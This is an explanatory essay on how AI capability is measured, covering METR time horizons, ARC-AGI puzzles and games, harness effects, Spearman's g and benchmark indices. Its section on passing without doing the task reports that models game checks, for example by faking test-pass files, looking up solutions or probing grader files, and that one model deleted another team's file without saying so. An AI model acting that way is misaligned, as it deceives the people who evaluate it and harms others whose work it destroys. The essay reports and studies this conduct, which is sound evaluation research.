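Block puzzles are very different from most of what people plan. METR instead gives models realistic tasks, mostly in software, that take people from seconds to days. One example, described on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program by making it run on graphics chips, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the method, which has four steps:

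1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks, and METR records whether it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task for people.
4. The model's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

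The curve resembles the Rasch model, with task length in place of difficulty. Suppose a model has a 27-hour horizon, and each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the natural logarithm of its odds of success. If *p* is its chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, then:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.6 × log₂(27 / *t*)

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length is 27 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 5.4 hours.

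| Length of task for a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |

The slope of 0.6 is only an illustration, but it shows why a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean someone can hand over a day's work and expect it to be finished. A company that needs 99% reliability could trust this model only with tasks that take about eight minutes or less.

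### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

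The trend is more certain than the number of hours. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and had estimated the rest. When it changed its set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks.

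In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were consistently too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. If all the timings are wrong by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same, because every horizon is scaled equally.

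However, successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

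It is also unclear how far the results apply to work that a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

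*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's results with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted these estimates from a separate index of AI ability, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that a model can do any job that takes a person 27 hours.

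### What a long task requires

A model that finishes a long task might have planned it well, but it might also have known a lot, kept going, or been good at fixing its mistakes. Better error correction alone can let a model finish longer tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a long task right 99% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The model has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. If it learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and it has the same chance of finishing 138 steps, twice as many, without being any better at planning.

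Knowledge can have a similar effect. A programmer who has never used a certain database may spend three hours reading the manual and one hour writing the program. METR would count this as a four-hour task, but a model that learned the manual in training only has to do the hour of programming. The harness also helps if it keeps a list of what the model has done and what remains.

Trial and error is harder to rule out in programming tests than with blocks. A model can usually run its program, read the error message and try again, as human programmers do. This is a good way to write software, but it lets the model find out by running the program some of what a planner would have to predict. Booking a wedding or launching a satellite requires more prediction, because some mistakes are too expensive to make even once.

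Still, trial and error alone can't explain success on most large projects. If a model stores a program's data the wrong way and the error appears only at the end, the model may have to rewrite the whole program. A model that regularly completes such projects probably anticipates some problems. But a task's length doesn't show how many problems it anticipated, since an eight-hour task might consist of sixteen unrelated half-hour repairs that need no overall plan.

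Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing two tasks of the same length, one with independent steps and one in which an early choice determines whether a later step is possible. A model that did equally well on both would be planning ahead, or at least using some substitute for it. Researchers could also limit the number of attempts, or change the goal halfway through and see whether the model revised the right steps. Unfamiliar games such as those in ARC-AGI-3 limit the use of recall, but they test learning as well as planning.

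### Passing without doing the task

A model can also pass a test by cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, if a test only checks for a file containing "all tests passed", a model can write that file without fixing the program. In Messick's terms, the score then depends on something irrelevant to the ability the test is supposed to measure.

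The security company Gray Swan tested how often models do this in 25 scenarios and published the results in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, a model that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't mention it.

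These rates don't show how much cheating raised the models' scores on other benchmarks, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect directly on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, 22 models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some models looked up published solutions online, and others found the answer in the testing software's files.

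Cheating could also inflate a time horizon. Suppose the model with the 27-hour horizon cheats in a fifth of its successful runs on 27-hour tasks. Counting those runs as failures lowers its success rate on these tasks from 50% to 40%. If the slope of the curve stays the same, its horizon falls to about 17 hours.

Testers can count cheated runs as failures, but they have to find them first. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses another language model to look for cheating, and treats the number of cases found as a minimum because that model may miss some. Efroni instead plants shortcuts in the tasks and uses a program that can detect when a model takes one. This is more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but a model may find others.

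Testers also have to decide what counts as cheating. A programmer who looks up a solution online is usually being efficient, but the same search can be cheating in a test. When Kouremetis gave the models strict instructions not to cheat, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the testing software. A pass obtained this way is poor evidence of cybersecurity skill, but it may be better evidence of planning, since a model that finds one method blocked and works out another has to predict what the new one will do.

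## Do tests of learning from experience measure learning?

A model that learns from experience should, after planning its way around one obstacle, get around a similar one faster. A single high score can't show that a model learned during the test, because the model may have practised on similar tasks beforehand. We need to know what it could do before the test, or give it a task it can't have practised.

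### When a model learns

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails. The model learned to write polite emails during training. On Monday a manager tells it that refunds over £50 need a signature, and it follows this rule for the rest of the conversation. On Tuesday the manager starts a new conversation, and the model can apply the rule only if something has kept a record of it.

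| When the model learns | What changes | In the example | Tests that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | The model's weights | It learns to write emails | Most benchmarks, though they show only the result |
| Within a session | The text the model can see | It follows the refund rule on Monday | The ARC tests |
| Across sessions, after release | Stored notes, or the weights | It still follows the rule on Tuesday | Tests that start a new session before checking |

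People who count learning from experience as part of intelligence usually mean learning that lasts. A new employee who had to be told the refund rule every morning wouldn't seem to be learning, even if they followed it well for the rest of the day. Schank's definition of intelligence as "getting better over time" also suggests lasting improvement. Chollet's definition is less demanding in this respect, because it measures how efficiently a system gains a skill, not how long the system keeps it.

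Training is a kind of learning, but it ends before anyone tests the model. An ordinary benchmark therefore shows what the model has learned but not how quickly it learned.

### The first two ARC tests

In Chollet's ARC puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. This tests learning within a session on a very small scale. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles. It tried combinations of operations that its programmers had written by hand, so they had supplied most of the knowledge it needed.

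The best entry in 2024 scored 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test using the examples in the puzzles. Because this system trained while taking the test, the first two rows of the table can overlap.

In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) presented this as a reason to update all intuitions about what AI could do. That run used 172 times as much computing as another run, which scored 75.7%. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed, so o3 had already seen puzzles of this sort.

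The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the originals. The winner of that year's contest scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the next contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%, the score needed for the grand prize. ARC Prize's rules require contest entries to run without internet access, so they can't use models like GPT or Claude. Those models had improved just as much. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on a separate set of private puzzles in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

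It is unclear how much of this progress came from learning during the test. The puzzles' designers suspect that the leading models had a great deal of practice beforehand. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), their technical report on the third version, describes how a developer could provide this practice. A model invents new puzzles of the same kind and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so a private puzzle is unlikely to be very different from all of them, even if the model has never seen it.

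The designers noticed one sign of this while testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, but its working referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC's colour code does. This is convincing evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles. It doesn't show how much they helped, because the model could have learned the colour code without learning how to solve the puzzles.

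### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. Each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or recognizable objects such as keys and flowers, and green never means "go". The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its contest. These 110 private games are harder than the public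 ones and deliberately different from them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of the ten finished every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI later estimated from records of play that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

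The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, compared with a typical person among those who finished the level:

level score = (person's actions / model's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25% for that level. If the model needs 50, it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the run at about that point to save money. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%.

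This is closer to Chollet's definition than the puzzles were. The puzzles gave full marks for a correct answer, regardless of how the solver reached it, but a player who needs a lot of experience of a game scores low even after winning. However, the score counts only actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them without penalty.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, none of the leading models scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two somewhat later models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 would settle on a wrong theory of a game and keep acting on it, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on a theory at all. In one game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified that something was being mirrored, but then it considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong and never used the mirroring idea.

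By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's private games with a standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
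| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison slightly understates the model's advantage, because the median excludes people who failed to finish the level. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to win.

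The results don't quite show that GPT-6 Astra learns faster than people. ARC Prize paid its testers for each game they solved and gave them at most 30 minutes per game, so they had a reason to save time but little reason to save actions. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker than working out what it will do. People are also much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while a human tester cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

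The model's notes are better evidence of learning than its score, because it could score well by luck or by already knowing the game, while the notes show it working out the rules. In one game it recorded which controls lengthened or turned which objects, and wrote plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". When another harness let it write programs, it built a maze solver for a game with guards, added rules for combat and the guards' patrols as it discovered them, and checked its predictions against what happened.

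### Two settings that tripled a score

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what information is kept between moves. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only its visible reply, which can include notes for later moves.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model had to work out the game afresh on every turn because it could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

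OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its private reasoning from earlier turns and summarized old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. On the public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much because it no longer had to rediscover the rules. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but both numbers come from the same model and the same games, with no training in between, so the settings are a good explanation for the rise.

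With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% when OpenAI's effort setting was "low" and 35.2% when it was "none". The higher score with no private reasoning seems strange, but the model may then have reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness kept. When its reasoning was preserved, the model scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so this affected the score far more than the effort setting did.

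### Adding an agent system

Other groups have added much more than memory. NVIDIA combined Claude Opus 5 with AVO, its agent system for speeding up programs on graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting record of what it has tried and found, and a supervisor steps in when the model repeats itself without making progress. The combination scored 100% on the 25 public games and completed all 183 levels, whereas ARC Prize had reported about 30% for Claude Opus 5.

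AVO did not necessarily add 70 points. NVIDIA itself warns against that conclusion because the two runs used different model settings as well as different software. The games also differed, since ARC Prize's figure is for the harder private ones. ARC Prize keeps scores from the public games off its official leaderboard because anyone can study those games in advance. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on them by repeating moves that people made.

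Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They reached 99% partly by replaying games. If Claude Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, a stronger model played it again and they kept the better result. When the stronger model did better, the score doesn't show that Opus 4.8 learned the game.

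A harness can also contain some of the solution. ARC Prize asked researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The model could evidently see the grid and use the controls well enough to win the first game. But the harness didn't improve the model's general ability to learn, or it should have helped with the second game too.

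### Is the learner the model or the whole system?

Playing a game doesn't change a language model's weights. Everything the model found out is in the text the harness kept, and deleting that text makes the model a beginner again. So strictly speaking, the model alone hasn't learned the game, though the model together with its memory has. We don't usually need this distinction for people, because they carry their memories with them.

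The different harnesses correspond to quite different situations for a human player:

| What the model has | A similar situation for a person |
|---|---|
| Visible notes and a record of recent moves | Playing with a notebook, but forgetting every thought after each move |
| All its earlier reasoning, or summaries of it | Playing with an ordinary memory |
| A place to write and run programs as well | Playing with a computer on the desk |
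| Strategies from people who know the games | Playing with a coach |

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats all companies' models alike and that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. The model gets all the information it needs and can write down whatever matters. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill that a model might need in a long project.

The argument for preserving the reasoning is that developers train their models to work this way and people use them like this. If we tested a person's ability to learn by making them forget their thoughts after every move, we would mostly be measuring how well they took notes. Chollet accepted much of this argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he objects to harnesses made for the benchmark, but not to general settings that every customer can use, as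 long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result and clearly labels the harness.

The harness that preserves reasoning seems the fairer test of whether a machine can learn a new game. It contains no information about the games, and it lets the model remember its reasoning, as every human tester could. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but even there it favours models that write good notes. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra gets a perfect score when it can remember its reasoning. Anyone who uses the standard score to measure learning has to decide whether note-taking is part of learning or, in Messick's terms, an irrelevant difficulty.

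Memory alone isn't enough either. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in OpenAI's experiment as GPT-6 Astra had in September, yet it scored 38.3% on the easier public games while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. Researchers could further separate the contributions of memory and the model by giving GPT-6 Astra's notes to a weaker model. If the weaker model played well immediately, most of the learning would be in the notes. If it still played badly, much of the apparent learning would depend on the ability to use them.

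### Learning that lasts until tomorrow

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system improves over weeks or months. Every game is new, human testers got only one attempt at each, and what a model learns in one game need not help it in the next. A model could score 100% and still need the shop's manager to repeat the refund rule on Tuesday.

A test of lasting learning would have to include several steps:

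1. Give the system a task and feedback on how it did.
2. End the session, so that only what the system has stored remains.
3. Some time later, give it a related task that it can't do just by repeating its old answers.
4. Give the same task to an identical copy that missed the first session, and compare the two.
5. Check that the system can still do what it could do before.

Without the copy, we couldn't tell learning from ability the system already had. The last step matters for systems that learn by changing their weights, since training a neural network on something new can damage what it learned earlier.

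NVIDIA's work on graphics chips comes close to testing some aspects of learning from experience. Its AVO system spent seven days improving a program for one calculation, exploring more than 500 ideas, and then needed only about 30 minutes to adapt the result to a related calculation. AVO may have been quick because of its experience, but a fresh copy might have been just as quick if given the finished program without the notes from those seven days. That would mean the seven days had improved the program rather than AVO.

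Stored notes may be enough for the refund rule, if the system looks them up when a customer asks for £60 back. It is less clear that they are enough for skills that are hard to put into words. When H.M. improved at mirror tracing, he learned something lasting that wasn't in any record he could consult. A model with fixed weights can't learn that way and can only read about what happened.

### Does this meet Chollet's definition?

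GPT-6 Astra clearly gained new skills with very little experience of the games themselves, which is a large part of what Chollet means by intelligence. But his formula also takes into account the relevant knowledge a system already had, and training on similar games could have given the model most of what it needed.

Prior knowledge affects the scores only if it helps with the games. GPT-6 Astra's vast reading in history and chemistry doesn't help, but practice at games does, and the scores don't show how much practice the model had. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, though it can't inspect a company's training data. The designers made the games different from each other and from existing video games, but a developer could still generate millions of practice games, some of which might resemble those in the test. The designers think similar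 practice is how models came to do so well on the earlier puzzles.

GPT-6 Astra's success was probably not entirely due to practice. Models that scored below 1% in March had already been trained on text about many video games, so general knowledge of games was not enough. OpenAI's two settings then tripled another model's score without further training. But nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of GPT-6 Astra's success was due to practice, and Chollet's measure can't be calculated without knowing that.

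It is easier to know what a model has learned from when it is small and trained from scratch. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small model on only about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. Claude Opus 5 solves 97.5% of a private set, after vastly more training. Vakde argues that ARC is still an open challenge for anyone interested in how little data a system needs.

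Under Chollet's definition, which of these two is more intelligent depends partly on the skill level required, because a system below that level gets no credit. If the requirement is to solve 40% of the puzzles, the small model is probably more intelligent, because it reached that level with much less experience. If the requirement is 90%, the small model gets no credit.

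## Can separate abilities be added up into one amount of intelligence?

Reasoning, planning and learning have separate tests, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. To say how intelligent it is overall, we have to combine the results. Psychologists have long had reason to do this for people, because someone who does well on one mental test usually does well on others.

### Spearman's general factor

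In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that boys at one preparatory school who ranked high in classics also tended to rank high in English, mathematics and even music. Spearman suggested that every subject depends partly on a general ability, which he called *g*, and partly on an ability specific to that subject.

A subject's *loading* is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing two subjects have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Factor analysis works backwards from this rule, starting with the correlations and looking for the loadings that reproduce them best. For Spearman's boys, the best loadings are about 0.96 for classics, 0.80 for English, 0.75 for mathematics and 0.65 for music:

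| Pair of subjects | Product of loadings | Actual correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and English | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Classics and mathematics | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Classics and music | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| English and mathematics | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| English and music | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics and music | 0.49 | 0.51 |

One factor therefore reproduces all six correlations to within 0.04. Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of its variation that g accounts for, which is 92% for classics but only 42% for music. Psychologists have since found positive correlations between almost all mental tests, and g typically accounts for 40–50% of the variation in a modern set of tests.

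### The same correlations without a general ability

Factor analysis summarizes correlations but doesn't show what causes them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, used dice to generate test scores that fitted Spearman's pattern, although nothing in the procedure corresponded to a general ability. Thomson thought that the mind contains a huge number of small elements, that every test draws on many of them, and that two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones.

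Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated elements. Test A uses a random 640 of them and test B a random 360, so they will share about 230. The correlation between the tests is the number they share divided by √(640 × 360), or 230 / 480 = 0.48. Given enough tests like these, factor analysis would give loadings of 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, whose product is also 0.48, even though there is no general ability in this example. A has the higher loading only because it uses more of the elements.

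Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006. They proposed that abilities start out unrelated and then help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook, for example, and a child who is good at mathematics can follow more of what they read. In a simple version with two abilities:

reading = *r* + ½ × mathematics

mathematics = *m* + ½ × reading

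Here *r* and *m* are the levels the child would reach without this help. If *r* is 6 and *m* is 3, the child reaches 10 in reading and 8 in mathematics. Even if *r* and *m* are uncorrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities have a correlation of 0.8.

We can't tell from the correlations alone which theory is right, but the theories make different predictions about development. If van der Maas is right, people who are good at one thing should later improve more at others. Rogier Kievit and colleagues found this in 2017 in teenagers and young adults. Better vocabulary predicted larger later gains in reasoning, and better reasoning predicted larger later gains in vocabulary. This supports the idea that abilities help each other develop, though a general ability or shared elements could also contribute.

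If Spearman was right, an overall score estimates something real that affects all the tests. Under the other two theories, it is more like a share-price index, which can usefully summarize hundreds of share prices without being the price of any actual share.

### A general factor across AI models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's analysis with AI models. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 language models on 12 tests and found positive correlations between the scores and a strong general factor. They left open whether this factor reflected intelligence or just how much the models had learned. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors explained the results better than one.

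Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factors like these are often a stand-in for model size (the number of weights). Larger models trained on more text get better in a fairly predictable way, and nothing similar is true of people. If size had a correlation of 0.9 with mathematics scores and 0.8 with law scores across a group of models, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) even if mathematics and law had nothing else in common. The general factor found by factor analysis would then be model size.

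Kearns therefore built a "structured capabilities model" with two steps. An AI model's size helps predict its capabilities, and those capabilities then predict its benchmark scores, with an allowance for measurement error. Ordinary factor analysis leaves out the first step. A rival method from computer science compresses many benchmark scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict other scores, but it makes no allowance for measurement error.

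Kearns compared the three methods using language models' results on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult tasks, from a public leaderboard. The structured model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalize unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that had apparently reflected model size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks that Kearns had left out of the fitting better than the computer scientists' method did.

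This is good evidence that mixing big and small models can produce a large general factor. It doesn't show that big models lack a general ability, because extra size might improve either one ability that helps with everything or many abilities separately.

Training could have the same effect as size. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) points out that AI companies try to make every new model better in many areas at once. If they do so by buying training data for each area, scores will rise together even if the areas have no ability in common. But some improvement seems to spread between tasks. Models have got better at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret, so they were probably not trained on it. They also write large programs nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that the tasks share something, though it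 could be Thomson's elements rather than a general ability.

A factor describes differences between members of a group, so even a very strong factor across models wouldn't be a mechanism inside any one of them. Towns with more dentists also have more bakeries and libraries, because all three increase with population, but no town has a general institution that produces all three. If every model were a copy of the same one, their scores wouldn't differ and there would be no factor to find, but the model would be just as capable. To look for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to change a single model, for example by training it only on mathematics and checking whether it also got better at law.

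### Three ways to combine two scores

Without a general ability to estimate, an overall score depends on the formula. Suppose model A scores 90 on one ability and 40 on another, while model B scores 60 on both:

| | First ability | Second ability | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 40 | 65 | 60 | 40 |
| Model B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and √(90 × 40) = 60. A has the higher arithmetic mean, B has the higher minimum, and their geometric means are equal.

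Each formula suits a different purpose. If the abilities are writing French and understanding English, and a company needs a translator, the minimum is a sensible choice, because elegant French won't help a translator who has misunderstood the original. If the company has two separate and equally valuable jobs, writing French advertisements and summarizing English emails, the mean makes more sense. The geometric mean is a compromise that lets a strength make up for a weakness, but less and less as the weakness gets worse.

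With a weighted mean, the ranking also depends on the weights, and A beats B only if the first ability gets more than 40% of the total weight. Legg and Hutter's formula is also a weighted sum, so changing the reference machine, which sets the weights, could reverse its ranking.

Any kind of mean also assumes that points gained on one test can offset points lost on the other. *General capability*, a forum post about benchmarks, suggests that benchmark data may show only which model is better, not by how much. In that case, we can't know whether A's 30-point lead on the first ability is larger than its 20-point deficit on the second.

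### Ten abilities at 10% each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult's versatility and skill at mental tasks. They took ten abilities from a standard psychological classification: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the total score. They left out physical skills such as moving and handling objects.

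GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. But GPT-5 got zero for storing long-term memories, so the geometric mean and minimum of its ability scores would both be zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. Fares Fourati proposed a formula that penalizes uneven abilities and gives GPT-5 about 24%.

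Even equal weights involve a choice, because they depend on how the list divides up the mind. Storing and retrieving long-term memories are listed as two abilities, which together count for 20%. If they were listed as one ability out of nine, they would count for 11%.

### Letting the data choose the weights

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed list of weights. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The formula is:

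expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This is the Rasch model with an added slope, which lets some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others do. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the available scores. The method can therefore compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests those two took.

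Suppose two models have abilities of 166 and 164, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 160, their expected scores are 65% and 60%. On one with a difficulty of 120, both are about 99%. In practice, the easy benchmark has very little weight in comparing these two models, though it could matter a lot for weaker ones.

Some of the data come from Epoch AI's own tests, including FrontierMath. Other data come from outside sources, which generally don't use the same harness for every model. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Epoch AI describes the method as "just an early attempt" at combining benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded and took part in the work, and its models are among those the index ranks.

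The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's ability, so it leaves out differences between areas. A model with a higher overall score can still score lower in a particular area. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Claude led 167 to 164.

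An index also can't measure what its benchmarks don't cover. The research company SemiAnalysis built one called GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 areas, including chip design and law. It chose areas where it expects the best models to be most valuable and excluded others, such as government and real estate. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first even though it was bad at software engineering. It might not have come first on an index made for programmers.

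### Nine tests and a published recipe

The testing company Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index, from October 2026, gives a quarter of the total to each of four categories, as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for realistic business projects | 15% |
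| | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out tasks across office apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing computer commands | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does the same for scientific tasks | 15% |
| | CritPt | Solves research problems in physics | 10% |
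| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts (10%) and avoids wrong guesses (5%) | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Answers very difficult exam questions | 10% |

The tests are in English and mostly use text. Artificial Analysis measures visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately, so they don't count towards the total. The index also barely measures whether models retain what they learn. The business projects in AA-Briefcase run over several weeks, but the model starts each task without its earlier work.

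How much a test affects the index depends on both its published weight and how the company converts its scores to a scale from 0 to 1. AA-Briefcase, which has a weight of 15%, produces an Elo rating based mainly on comparing models' work in pairs. The company converts this rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points is therefore worth 200 / 2,000 × 15 = 1.5 points on an index that runs to 100. If the company had divided by 4,000, the same lead would be worth half as much, with the published weight unchanged.

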